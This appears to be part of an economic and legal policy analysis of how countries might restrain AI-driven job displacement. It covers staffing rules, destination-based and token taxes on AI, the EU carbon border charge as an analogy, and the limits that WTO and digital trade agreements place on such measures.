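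Taxi passengers cannot get around a limit on robotaxis by buying the service elsewhere, because a taxi in another city cannot take them home. In August 2025, New York City let Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, begin testing its cars on condition that a trained specialist sat behind the wheel. The condition was a safety measure, but it has the same effect as a human-staffing rule, since a robotaxi with a paid person in the driver's seat saves no labor.

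If a city kept such a rule permanently, passengers would pay higher fares than they would without it. Suppose the driver accounts for $12 of a $20 fare and an automated system would cost $4 a ride. The rule then costs the passenger up to $8 a ride, which is far more noticeable than half a cent on a pair of shoes. Even though low leakage removes the pressure from foreign competitors, passengers who have used cheaper robotaxis elsewhere might still press the city to drop the rule.

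Licensing also limits leakage, as it does for legal work in California. The licensing authority can punish a lawyer who breaks the state's new rule on AI without having to reach anyone abroad. Clients pay higher fees as a result. But licensing protects the final service better than the work behind it, because a lawyer or an accountant can still buy research or bookkeeping from a foreign supplier unless the rule covers those tasks too.

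In public services, the government is the employer, so it can decide how much AI to use. If a tax office keeps 10,000 clerks at $50,000 each, and AI could do their work for $50 million a year, keeping the clerks costs taxpayers an extra $450 million a year. The finance ministry will see that cost in every budget. Contractors can still move work abroad, but the government can write staffing requirements into its contracts and refuse to pay a company that breaks them.

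In all these sectors, the protection depends on how lawmakers define the human's role. A rule that requires a person in the driver's seat keeps the job in the city. A rule that only requires a person to supervise each car would let the company hire supervisors abroad to watch by video. Port operators could do the same with remotely controlled cranes. Both arrangements would comply with a law requiring human supervision, but they would make the jobs tradable.

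## Taxes and charges at the border

A government usually can't stop a foreign company from using AI, but it can tax what that company sells to the country's residents. If this tax matches the one domestic companies pay for using AI, companies can't avoid it by sending work abroad. Whether this protects jobs depends on where the tax applies and whether officials can tell how much AI was used to produce an imported service.

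### Where a tax applies

An origin-based tax applies where a company makes something, and a destination-based tax applies where the customer buys it. Value-added tax (VAT) is a familiar destination-based tax. About 170 countries have one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

Companies collect VAT at each step of production. At a rate of 20 percent, a mill sells cloth to a shirtmaker for $50 plus $10 in tax, which the mill sends to the government. The shirtmaker sells the shirt to a customer for $100 plus $20 in tax, subtracts the $10 it paid on the cloth and sends the other $10 to the government. The government receives $20 in total, all of it paid by the customer.

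If the shirtmaker exports the shirt instead, it charges no VAT and the government refunds the $10. A customer who imports a $100 shirt pays $20 in VAT. Taxing imports and refunding exports in this way is called a border adjustment. It makes the tax depend on where the customer is, so the shirtmaker can't lower it by moving the factory.

Suppose the government instead charged $20 for every shirt sewn in the country. Domestic shirts would cost $120 everywhere and foreign shirts $100, so shirtmakers would have a good reason to leave. If the tax covered everything the country produced, a fall in wages or the currency might offset it, but a tax on AI alone is too narrow for the government to rely on that.

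Some American proposals are origin-based. In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden released a draft tax on data center operators to fund help for displaced workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026). A House bill would charge large data centers 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, as Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. A data center in Canada could serve American customers without owing this charge. The Tax Foundation, a US research group, warns that taxing data centers could push them abroad, along with other AI investment. Even if no data centers moved, an American call-center agent could lose work to a model running in Quebec as easily as to one in Virginia.

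### A service that costs 100 or 10

Suppose a service costs 100 if people in Home do it and 10 if AI does it, whatever country the AI is in. Competition keeps prices equal to costs, and foreign companies use AI. Home charges a tax of 90 on each service that AI performs in Home, so its companies have no reason to replace people. The table shows what each seller would then have to charge.

| Home's policy | Home market: Home's workers | Home market: Home's AI | Home market: foreign AI | Export market: Home's workers | Export market: Home's AI |
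|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Tax of 90 on AI used in Home | 100 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| The same tax, also charged on imports | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same tax, charged on imports and refunded on exports | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Ban on AI, with a charge of 90 on imports | 100 | none | 100 | 100 | none |

The tax alone protects nobody, because foreign sellers still charge 10 and take the home market. Once they also owe 90 on what they sell in Home, they lose their price advantage there, and Home's workers can keep serving home buyers.

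In the export market, foreign companies charge 10 regardless of Home's policy. A Home company that uses AI can match them if the government refunds the 90 it paid in AI tax. But a company that employs people has paid no AI tax, so it gets no refund and must still charge 100. The refund therefore keeps exporters competitive only by letting them automate.

If 600 of Home's 1,000 service workers serve home buyers and 400 serve foreigners, the tax can protect at most the first 600. Withholding the refund wouldn't save the other 400, because foreign customers would buy elsewhere. For the Philippine outsourcing industry, whose customers are mostly abroad, even a perfectly enforced border adjustment would protect very few jobs.

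A ban leaves the government with no AI tax to refund. To sell human-made services abroad at 10, Home would have to subsidize each one by 90, if trade law allowed it. Taxpayers would cover nine-tenths of the cost of services that foreigners use. The import charge would raise little money for this, since imports that cost as much as the domestic service wouldn't sell well.

A charge on AI also leaves imports made by people untaxed. If workers abroad can do the service for 40, they will win Home's customers. The government could charge 90 on every imported service, however the supplier produced it, but that would be an ordinary tariff.

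Other Home companies are at a disadvantage too. A machine maker that buys 1,000 of these services pays 100,000, while its foreign competitor pays 10,000. Refunding the AI tax on exported machines wouldn't help, because people did the work and nobody paid the tax. To protect the machine maker even in the home market, the government would have to put a charge on imported machines for the AI services used to make them.

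### Token taxes at the point of use

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for taxing AI where people use it. The AI company would owe a percentage of what it bills for tokens, the units of text or data that a model processes. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, so the company could not reduce it by moving its servers. For example, Greece would collect the tax on use by a customer in Greece even if the model ran in the United States.

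The company would have an incentive to report too few tokens. Irwin and colleagues would therefore make the cloud company that runs the model check the count, in up to three stages:

- The cloud company compares the reported tokens with its own records, without looking inside the model.
- If that fails, the AI company pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, with separate rates for different languages.
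- As a last resort, auditors examine how the model generates its output.

Irwin and colleagues consider the first two methods unsolved research problems, so for now an auditor would need inside access, which AI companies may resist to protect their intellectual property. Counting tokens from outside is hard partly because software can divide the same sentence into tokens in several ways. Some models also produce reasoning that the customer never sees, and a provider could secretly run a cheaper model than the one it claims to be running.

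A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids the system because it buys no tokens and uses no cloud company. To address this, Irwin and colleagues suggest research on an international registry of advanced chips and ways for hardware to record its own use.

Imported services escape the tax more easily, because the proposal is destination-based for AI but not for the things companies make with AI. If a Greek bank hires a call center in Manila, it buys answered calls rather than tokens. The center's AI supplier bills the center in the Philippines, so Greece collects nothing. If the tax rate were high enough to protect the jobs of the bank's own agents, the bank would save a great deal by sending the calls to Manila.

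The proposal also exempts AI that one business sells to another. It follows *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), which explains that taxes on business purchases build up along a supply chain and discourage productive investment. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to raise revenue. But businesses buy most labor-replacing AI, so a bank that replaced 500 agents with it would not owe the tax, even though a student who pays for a chatbot would.

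Korinek and Lockwood would also tax automated services such as AI customer support when companies provide them to consumers. But banks, for example, seldom charge separately for phone support, so there would often be no price to tax.

If a tax meant to protect jobs is to work, businesses can't get it back the way they get back VAT. The shirtmaker recovers the tax on its cloth, so VAT doesn't influence how it makes shirts. If the bank could recover the tax on its AI, the tax would give it no added reason to keep its human agents. The tax has to remain a cost to the company that replaces workers. The government then has to work out how much of the tax businesses paid in producing each export, because the invoice won't show the amount as a VAT invoice does.

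### Two bills in the US Congress

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in the House on August 6, 2026, would create a token tax. A company would owe either 2 percent of the market value of the tokens its models process or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services and from certain deals with affiliated companies, whichever is larger, as Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

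A company with $100 million in AI revenue would owe $3 million, unless its tokens were worth more than $150 million. Its tokens might be worth that much if it gave away much of its service or used its models mainly for its own work.

These rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent and rise if it goes higher. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them, according to the summary of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* by PRIA, a legislation-tracking service. The revenue would fund a new agency to create jobs in fields such as housing, infrastructure and child care.

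At the starting rate, the tax would do little to stop companies from replacing workers, since it would raise the price of the AI service in the example only from 10 to 10.30. Higher unemployment would raise the rate, but a percentage tax on cheap AI has to be very large to change a company's decision. The bill would mainly pay for new jobs after AI has replaced old ones.

The tax falls on companies that develop, modify or sell access to certain large models. Neither PRIA's summary nor the sponsors' account, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), addresses foreign sellers or imports made with AI. Even if foreign AI companies owed the tax on their American sales, it would not apply when an American retailer bought customer support from a call center in Manila, because the retailer would not be buying AI. If the tax covered American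 developers' sales abroad, it would apply to some of the AI used to produce such imports, but the call center could switch to a Chinese model.

For open-weight models, the sponsors would tax companies that deploy them to reduce workforce costs. This closes a gap in the token tax but requires officials to determine why a company employs fewer people, the same difficulty that California's legislators had with layoff notices.

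The other bill, the *Halting International Relocation of Employment Act* (2025), or HIRE Act, does reach foreign sellers, because it would tax their American customers. An American business would pay a 25 percent tax on payments to foreign companies or people for services that directly or indirectly benefit consumers in the United States. If a service also benefited consumers elsewhere, the tax would apply only to the part of the payment for the American benefit. The Treasury could require company officers to certify the nature of the payments under penalty of perjury.

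Businesses also couldn't deduct the payments from their taxable profit. At the US corporate tax rate of 21 percent, a deductible payment of 10 costs a profitable company 7.90 after tax. Under the bill, the same payment would cost 12.50, or 58 percent more. That is still much less than the 79 it costs after tax to pay people 100.

The bill would offer more protection against foreign workers. If people abroad charged 70 for the service, the tax and the lost deduction would in effect raise their price to about 111, above the 100 that Americans charge. But the bill doesn't tax AI run in the United States, which could do the work for 10, so it might shift work from people abroad to AI in American data centers.

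The tax doesn't depend on how the supplier did the work, so it covers AI-made services without anyone having to measure the AI in them, but it also gives foreign suppliers no incentive to employ people. It applies only to payments made in the course of business, so it misses services that consumers buy directly from abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Week in Insights* (September 2025) called the proposal a service-sector tariff in practice and warned that it would raise technology costs because there were too few trained workers at home to take over immediately.

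An attempt to pass an earlier version of the HIRE Act by unanimous consent failed in the Senate, according to McDermott's *HIRE Act would significantly impact outsourcing payments* (2025). The later version was to apply to payments from January 2026, but PRIA's *HIRE Act* page still lists it only as introduced.

A government could tax AI at home and make businesses pay a matching charge on imported services. To avoid taxing foreign workers' labor as well, it would have to know how much of each imported service AI had produced.

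### The EU's carbon border charge

The European Union already charges for the carbon emitted in making some imports, even though customs officers can't see those emissions in the finished product. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) covers steel, cement, aluminum, fertilizers, electricity and hydrogen (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026). The EU makes its own producers hold permits for their emissions, but for years it gave many of those permits away so that companies could compete with countries where carbon was cheaper. CBAM is meant to replace those free permits and came fully into force in January 2026 (Neder, *A guide to the EU CBAM*, 2026).

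To measure the emissions embedded in steel, the producer starts with the fuel and raw materials its plant used, whose carbon content is known. It adds emissions from making certain inputs and divides the total by the tonnes of steel produced. An independent verifier checks the result. An importer without verified figures can use default values, which are often higher than a plant's actual emissions.

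Once the EU has withdrawn all the free permits, the charge on a tonne of steel will be:

charge = *e*(*p* − *f*)

Here *e* is the embedded emissions, *p* is the EU's carbon price and *f* is the carbon price already paid abroad. If making a tonne of steel causes 2 tonnes of emissions and the EU price is €80 per tonne of emissions, the importer owes €160. If the steelmaker already paid €30 per tonne of emissions at home, the importer owes only €100, and the other €60 has gone to the foreign government. This gives other governments a reason to price carbon themselves, because otherwise the EU collects the money.

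Economic models suggest that such a charge can reduce the emissions that shift abroad. Branger and Quirion pooled 25 modeling studies in 2014 and found that, on average, 14 percent of the emissions a country cut would reappear abroad without a border charge, and 6 percent with one. Most models treat the charge as fixed. *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) also includes a version in which the charge changes with carbon prices at home and abroad, as the EU's actual charge does.

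*The impact of emissions trading schemes on trade* (Klement, 2026) describes a study by de Santis and colleagues of the years before CBAM. As the EU extended its carbon market, imports from within the EU rose, even though carbon became more expensive there. Klement infers that common rules and less paperwork outweighed cheaper production elsewhere.

These findings may not carry over to AI, because the price differences are much larger. If steel costs €600 a tonne, the €160 charge adds 27 percent to its price, while the tax in the example adds 900 percent to the price of AI. With that much to gain, far more companies would go abroad if there were no border charge, or try to evade the charge if there were one.

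The data from 2026 don't yet show whether CBAM reduces leakage. Importers declared 1.66 million tonnes of covered goods in the first six days of the year, about 98 percent of it iron and steel, according to Argus Media's *CBAM 'successfully' in force since start of year* (2026). Analysts at S&P Global found that steel and fertilizer imports fell in the first week of January but appeared to recover in the second.

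Alwyn Hopkins of the consulting firm EY believed that, by November, the EU's charge and a similar British one due in 2027 were changing where steel came from (cited in Silva, 2026, *UK and EU carbon border rules reshape steel trade flows*). Das writes in *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* that small Indian exporters faced extra costs and weaker European demand.

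A fall in imports could come from paperwork as much as from the carbon price. Endow and Vlasov, of the commodities research firm CRU, found that a shortage of verifiers had forced importers of stainless steel to use the high default values or buy much less from abroad. The EU is also phasing the charge in, with full charges due in 2034. In 2026 it withdrew only 2.5 percent of the free permits, so an importer whose steel matched the EU's emissions benchmark had to pay for only that share of its emissions. The European Commission will publish its first regular report on how the system is working by the end of 2027, according to ICAP, an international forum on carbon markets.

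Several trading partners have moved toward pricing carbon. Turkey, a leading source of the goods declared in January, passed a law in 2025 to set up a carbon market. China extended its national market to steel, cement and aluminum the same year. CBAM probably influenced the timing, but China had announced its market in 2017, four years before the Commission proposed the charge. Britain has a carbon market and plans a border charge, but Hopkins expects differences between the British and EU systems to delay exemptions for each side's goods even if the carbon markets link.

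An AI charge could create a similar incentive. If Home credited AI taxes paid abroad against its own charge, the Philippines could tax the AI in services it sold to Home and keep the revenue, without making those services more expensive for buyers in Home. It would not have this reason to tax AI in services sold to other countries or used by Filipinos.

CBAM also illustrates the machine maker's problem. Charging imported steel but not imported goods made of steel puts European manufacturers at a disadvantage, because they pay more for their materials. The Commission has proposed extending the charge to 180 products made with steel and aluminum (Silva, *EU industrial emissions fall as Commission outlines proposed CBAM extension*, 2026). On December 1, 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal to strengthen the mechanism (Council of the EU, *Carbon border adjustment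 mechanism*, 2026). As first designed, however, CBAM gives no refund on exports, so it does less for European companies that sell abroad.

### Measuring the AI in a service

Carbon emissions are easier to trace than AI use. Burning a tonne of a given coal releases a predictable amount of carbon dioxide, and a steelworks can't make steel from ore without buying large amounts of fuel or electricity, so an inspector can compare the company's reported emissions with its purchases. A translation has no comparable link to how someone produced it. A person and a model can write the same sentence, and a translator who corrects a machine's draft may leave no sign of having used one.

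Choosing a unit to tax is also a problem. One price can apply to all carbon dioxide emissions because a tonne does the same damage whichever plant releases it. But a million tokens might replace a week of someone's work or help a programmer look for a bug, and models may need fewer tokens for the same job as they improve.

The remaining difficulties are practical. Steel is easier to charge at the border because it passes through customs and comes from a few large plants that are hard to move. A small office selling translations can deliver them over the internet, subcontract part of the work and switch AI models overnight.

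Default values would help with some services, such as call centers. Home could assume that AI handled every imported call unless the supplier proved otherwise with payroll and call records. If a human agent can handle 10 calls an hour, a center that reports 50 calls for each hour of paid work has probably used AI for about 40 of them, and Home would charge for those 40.

This works best when the output is countable and each unit takes a fairly predictable amount of labor. It wouldn't work well for software or legal research, where one person's hour may be worth ten of another's. A supplier could also keep people on the payroll to watch AI do the work. A company that uses both human agents and AI could assign the humans to Home's customers and the AI to everyone else. Its records would be truthful and it would owe nothing, but Home's workers would still have lost the call work to people abroad,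 and the company might use as much AI as before.

### Higher prices and slower adoption

Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation argues that a special tax on AI would be regressive because companies would pass it on to consumers, according to Bloomberg Government. Casar's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) proposes charging AI providers instead of consumers. Providers would then send the money to the government, but they could still raise their prices, and their business customers could raise theirs. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel expect the cost of a token tax to spread through the economy wherever companies use AI as an input.

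The burden on customers depends on the tax rate. A 3 percent tax on AI that handles a call for 50 cents adds 1.5 cents, which few customers would notice. A tax high enough to keep people in the job makes customers pay 100 for a service that could have cost 10. Korinek and Lockwood suggest offsetting the burden on poorer households through other taxes and benefits. But a tax that keeps companies from using AI raises no money to fund that offset.

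Gordon and Patel make the related objection that one tax cannot both slow AI sharply and raise a lot of revenue. In the example, a tax of 89 raises 89 per service and protects no workers, while a tax of 91 protects those who serve home buyers and raises nothing. Across a whole economy, the shift from raising revenue to protecting jobs would be gradual as the tax rose, because AI is much cheaper than people for some tasks and only slightly cheaper for others. A moderate tax could preserve some jobs and raise money from tasks companies automate anyway. Governments would still have to choose which aim matters more when setting the rate.

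The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which also opposes robot taxes, objects that AI taxes would slow adoption and hit small companies hardest. Its *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*, written for a South Korean newspaper, argues that large technology firms can absorb higher costs while smaller ones often cannot. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI companies with revenue below a threshold, but that wouldn't help a small manufacturer that buys AI from a large provider. Casar's idea of a higher rate for AI used by big corporations would help more, if those corporations couldn't buy AI through smaller firms.

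Casar sees slowing adoption as part of the tax's purpose, since delaying layoffs gives workers time to adapt. That is a reasonable argument for a temporary tax in a country where displaced workers have trouble finding new jobs. The argument is weaker in South Korea, where the workforce is shrinking and, in ITIF's view, small companies and service firms need AI to become more productive.

Casar responds to the objection that taxing American companies would help China by saying he doesn't want a race to the bottom in which workers in both countries lose. Border adjustment is a more practical answer. An American company would get the tax back on what it sold in Brazil, and a Chinese company would pay it on what it sold in the United States, so the tax itself would give neither an advantage in either market. The American company might still fall behind abroad if the tax led it to use less AI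 at home, because it would have less practice organizing its work around the technology.

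## What trade law allows

If a country requires call centers on its own soil to use human workers, its trading partners have little reason to object, because foreign centers may still use AI and some will gain business from the rule. To keep the work from going abroad, though, the government has to extend the rule to foreign call centers that serve domestic customers. The rule then restricts trade in services, and foreign governments can challenge it under the GATS, the WTO's treaty on services.

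The governments that finished negotiating the GATS in 1994 did not have AI in mind. In *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*, Chen (2025), a law professor in Taiwan, considers a "human-first" rule much like this one, under which people handle every customer interaction and AI may only assist them. Chen believes many measures that protect workers from AI either violate WTO law or have unclear legal status under it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, Chander finds more room for governments to regulate foreign AI, but the examples concern safety and fairness rather than jobs.

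### Whether the country opened the sector

Each WTO member has a schedule listing the service sectors it has opened to foreign suppliers and how they may supply each one. An agent in Manila who answers a call from Chicago is supplying a service across the border, which is known as mode 1. A country that has not opened its call center sector to mode 1 can shut out foreign call centers completely, so it can also require them to use human agents, as long as it treats all WTO members alike. Jose (2026) notes in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* that many developing countries have made only limited commitments on cross-border supply, so they may already be free to impose such a requirement.

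At least 77 countries have opened data processing to foreign suppliers, but any of them that kept call-answering services closed can probably still keep out AI software that answers calls. Chander considers a similar case, in which a company that sells AI medical diagnosis claims access under a data-processing commitment. He thinks the claim would probably fail because the more specific description of a service normally prevails, so the company would need a commitment on health services. By the same reasoning, software that answers calls is a call-answering service, even though it also processes data.

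### Online gambling and the quota of zero

The most important precedent for a country that did open the sector is *US–Gambling*, a dispute over betting. In 2003, Antigua and Barbuda complained that American law kept its online gambling companies from serving customers in the United States. The United States argued unsuccessfully that it had never meant to include gambling when it opened "other recreational services (except sporting)" to cross-border supply.

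The WTO panel also held that a country that opens a sector in mode 1 must accept delivery by any means, including the internet, unless its schedule provides otherwise, a principle lawyers call technological neutrality. In a later case, the WTO's appeals judges ruled that China's commitments on audiovisual products covered electronic distribution, whether or not it had been feasible when China joined. Chen and Chander both infer that old commitments can cover services performed by AI.

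A government could still argue that these rulings concern how a service reaches the customer, while AI changes who performs it. A call answered by AI travels over the same telephone line as one answered by a person, so the human-staffing rule leaves every means of delivery open. Neither ruling decided whether a country must also accept every way of producing a service.

Antigua's second argument was about market access. A country may not limit the number of foreign suppliers in a sector it has opened, or the quantity they sell, unless it reserved the right to do so. American law set no numerical limit, but the appeals judges treated a complete ban on remote gambling as a quota of zero. Chander thinks a foreign government could use the same argument against a ban on automated insurance decisions. It could also describe a human-staffing rule as a quota of zero on calls answered by AI.

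The government can reply that the rule doesn't exclude any call center. One in Manila may sell as many calls as it likes if people answer them, just as a foreign engineering firm may sell its designs if licensed engineers draw them. Donald Regan, an American law professor, went further in *A Gambling Paradox* (2007) and argued that a ban that applies equally to domestic and foreign suppliers isn't a quota at all. The appeals judges had already rejected that view for a ban on all remote supply. But a staffing rule is closer to a professional qualification than to such a ban, so the government would have a reasonable defense against a complaint on behalf of call centers. Its defense would be weaker if the complaint were on behalf of a company that sells only AI agents and employs nobody who could take the calls.

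### Whether people and AI provide "like" services

In sectors it has opened, a country must also treat foreign services no less favorably than "like" domestic ones, an obligation known as national treatment. Two services are generally alike if they compete for the same customers. A caller who wants to change a flight may not care whether a person or a machine does it, which suggests that the services are alike. Some callers prefer people, but Chen doubts that governments can rely on this as AI improves. A rule that protects human agents from AI also undermines the claim that the two services are not alike, since the agents would not need protection if AI did not compete with them.

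In *US–Gambling*, the United States argued that a virtual casino was unlike a real one because software determined the results. The panel never decided the point, and Chander's chapter identifies no later ruling on whether the method of supply can make two services unlike. A government that wants to treat AI services differently from human ones still has some grounds for optimism, because regulation of services often covers how people do the work. Customers can't easily judge the quality of an audit or a bridge design, so governments regulate the training and procedures behind it.

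Even if the services are alike, the complaining country must show that the rule puts its suppliers at a disadvantage. Suppose AI answers 90 percent of calls at foreign centers and 10 percent at domestic ones. The same rule would force much greater changes on the foreign centers. If both used AI equally, the complaint would be weaker.

The government would also have to treat its trading partners equally, which could lead to a dispute if the rule allows AI under human supervision. Chen imagines a country that exports fully automated systems complaining that the rule favors countries that export systems designed to assist human agents. A panel would then have to decide whether the two kinds of AI are alike, using the same distinction between replacing and assisting workers that legislators already find hard to draw.

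### Exceptions for morals and public order

A government that breaks one of these obligations can still win a dispute if an exception applies. The GATS has exceptions for public morals, public order, health, privacy and fraud, among other things, but none for employment. Chen proposes that WTO members count protecting workers from machines, but not protecting industries from trade, as a matter of public morals. The human-staffing rule fits this proposal fairly well because it lets foreign agents answer the calls.

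Liu and Lin (2020) offer some support for leaving such moral choices to each country. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Trade Governance*, they compare how governments treat robot lawyers, self-driving vehicles and other uses of AI, and trace the differences to each society's economic, cultural and political interests.

The government would next have to show that the rule is necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim. Chander cites Germany, which allows automated insurance decisions but requires insurers to offer human review of refusals. A complaining country could propose something similar for call centers, such as a right to speak to a person on request. That might protect callers' dignity but would save few jobs, so to defend its rule the government would have to persuade the panel that the jobs themselves are a moral concern.

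Finally, the government can't use an exception as cover for discrimination. The United States failed this test in *US–Gambling*. The appeals judges accepted that its gambling laws were necessary to protect public morals. But the United States couldn't show that it applied them equally, because another American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. A human-staffing rule that exempted small domestic call centers could fail for the same reason.

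A country that expects to lose can withdraw its commitment and offer its trading partners compensation in other sectors. The United States began doing this for gambling in 2007. But the GATS has no emergency provision that lets a country suspend a commitment when imports surge. It requires members to negotiate one, but they have never agreed on it.

### Taxes and subsidies on services

A tax is easier to defend than a ban. If Home taxes all AI services at 90, it treats domestic and foreign suppliers alike. If it bans AI at home and charges 90 on imports, only foreign suppliers pay the charge, so they can more easily show discrimination. The HIRE Act's 25 percent tax has a similar weakness because it applies only to payments to foreigners. The United States would have trouble defending it in any sector it has opened to foreign suppliers.

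Subsidies for human-made services face few obstacles. As Chen points out, the GATS has no general rules against subsidizing services, although it instructs members to negotiate some. Chen worries that governments can use this gap to subsidize AI that replaces workers in other countries. The gap also lets Home pay its exporters the subsidy of 90 per service.

### Goods made with AI

WTO rules on goods leave less room for limits on how a producer works. In Chander's example of the traditional distinction, a ban on selling fish below a certain size concerns the product, while a ban on landing fish caught in driftnets concerns how it was produced. A ban on shirts sewn by robots also concerns production. A robot and a person can sew identical shirts, so a panel would probably find the shirts alike, and the importing country would need an exception to keep its ban.

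Countries have sometimes obtained exceptions to trade rules. The United States restricted imports of shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles. After it changed how it applied the law, the WTO's appeals judges accepted the restriction in 2001 under an exception for conserving natural resources. The only exception that deals directly with labor conditions allows bans on goods made by prisoners. A government could also appeal to the exception for public morals, but it would have to explain why using robots is immoral for sewing shirts but acceptable for welding cars.

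Border adjustment has a firmer legal basis for imports. A country may charge imports the equivalent of a tax it places on like domestic goods. In 1987, a panel under the earlier trade agreement on goods accepted an American tax on imported chemicals that matched the tax domestic producers paid on the raw materials. Home could cite this case if it taxed imported machines for the AI services used to design them. But the raw materials went into the chemicals, whereas AI leaves nothing in a machine that an official could identify. Governments discussed taxes on such hidden inputs as early as 1970 but did not reach agreement.

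Refunds on exports are riskier. Governments may refund a sales tax on an exported good, but not a tax on profits or wages. For taxes on inputs, the WTO's subsidy agreement clearly protects refunds on materials that become part of the product and on the energy, fuel and catalysts used to make it, but it does not list AI services. If Home refunded its tax on the AI used to make exported machines, other countries could call the refund an export subsidy, which the agreement forbids. Similar doubts were one reason the EU introduced its carbon charge without an export refund. Home could more freely refund the tax on exported AI services, because the subsidy agreement covers only goods.

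### Why job losses may not justify a safeguard

A country facing a surge of imported goods can impose a safeguard, a temporary tariff or quota. It has to show that the imports have caused or threaten to cause serious injury to a domestic industry. Investigators consider sales, output, productivity, profits and employment together. Chen warns that job losses alone may not be enough. If a shoe factory meets foreign competition by replacing 600 of its 1,000 workers with AI, its output and profits may hold up, and investigators may find no serious injury.

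If a country restrained AI, its factories couldn't automate, so they would lose sales and profits as well as workers. That injury would be easy to prove. It would be harder to show that imports caused it, because investigators aren't allowed to blame imports for harm that has another cause. Exporters would argue that the government's own rule was hurting the factories.

Chen finds other problems with safeguards. A safeguard applies to one product at a time, while AI affects many industries at once. Workers may leave an industry before help arrives. The country generally has to restrict imports from all sources and may owe its trading partners compensation, which small countries can rarely afford.

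### Customs duties on electronic transmissions

Until March 2026, WTO members also had an agreement not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions. They adopted this moratorium in 1998 and usually renewed it about every two years. At that month's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the United States wanted to extend it to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted another two years. According to Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026), the conference closed early on March 30 without an agreement, so the moratorium lapsed.

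The moratorium had lapsed twice before, in 1999 and 2003, when conferences collapsed over other issues, and members later restored it. This time they disagreed about the moratorium itself. Türkiye announced in May that it would not block a temporary extension, but the WTO's General Council met in October without reaching a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

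The lapse removes a political obstacle more than a legal one. Jose explains that the moratorium was a declaration outside the main WTO treaties, so no country could bring a case for breaking it. Members never agreed on what it covered. Some thought it protected only the signal, leaving countries free to tax the film or software it carried, while others thought it protected everything sent over a network, including services. A government that wanted to charge duties would also have to decide what an answered call is worth, where it came from and when it crossed the border.

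The moratorium's importance to a country restraining AI depends on the kind of charge the country imposes. A tax on both domestic and foreign AI services isn't a customs duty, so Home could have introduced one while the moratorium was in force. A charge on imports alone, which Home would need if it banned AI domestically, looks much more like a duty.

Many countries have promised not to charge each other duties on transmissions. On March 28, two days before the lapse, 66 WTO members accounting for about 70 percent of world trade adopted a plan to bring an Agreement on Electronic Commerce into force, according to DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), a statement issued by Australia, Japan and Singapore. The group has since grown to 67. The agreement bans duties on both the signal and its content, and the ban is meant to be permanent.

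The agreement is not yet in force. It needs 45 ratifications, which its coordinators hope to have by mid-2027 (Kanth, *WTO*, 2026). Its legal status is also in dispute because WTO members have not agreed by consensus to add it to the organization's rules. India and Pakistan asked what authority the group had to use WTO staff and institutions, and the United States, which had left the group, said the text was "not a WTO agreement," as Trade β Blog reported in *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). In October, the United States argued that the WTO's director-general had no authority to receive the ratifications, and the EU defended her right to do so (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'*, 2026).

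A separate group of 23 members promised that from May 8 they would not charge each other duties on transmissions or their content, rather than wait for a wider deal.

### Promises in digital trade agreements

Regional and bilateral agreements often restrict governments more than WTO rules do. The United States' agreement with Mexico and Canada, which took effect in 2020, has a digital trade chapter that bans customs duties on digital products and discrimination against foreign ones. It also limits each government's power to block data transfers across borders or to demand a company's source code as a condition of selling its software.

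These provisions don't directly prevent a country from requiring human agents, but they restrict how it can enforce that requirement. Blocking a foreign AI provider's website could violate the promise on data transfers unless the government had a legitimate public purpose and went no further than necessary. The source-code provision could hinder the audits that a token tax may need. Regulators can demand code for a specific investigation or inspection, but routine audits of every provider might not qualify.

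Jose cites a Digital Policy Alert analysis of more recent tariff deals between the United States and nine trading partners. It found that the United States sought digital commitments by threatening higher tariffs on other trade, not by opening its own market in return. The commitments cover digital services taxes, data transfers, customs duties, and discrimination against American digital products and services. Indonesia, for example, agreed to eliminate the tariff categories it had created for software and other digital goods, which carried a rate of zero.

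A country that has signed such a deal could still limit AI from every source. But if its companies mostly use American AI, US officials could argue that the limit discriminates in practice. Some of the deals may also lack the GATS exceptions for morals and public order, which would be the country's most likely defense.

### How much the rules bind

The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. Panels still rule on complaints, but a government that loses can file an appeal that nobody will hear, which stops the ruling from taking effect. In October, the WTO (2026) described four tracks of reform talks, none of which was about settling disputes.

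Some countries have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, and both the EU and the Philippines take part. If the EU applied a human-staffing rule to Philippine call centers, the Philippines could therefore get a final ruling. It couldn't get one against the United States, which has not joined.

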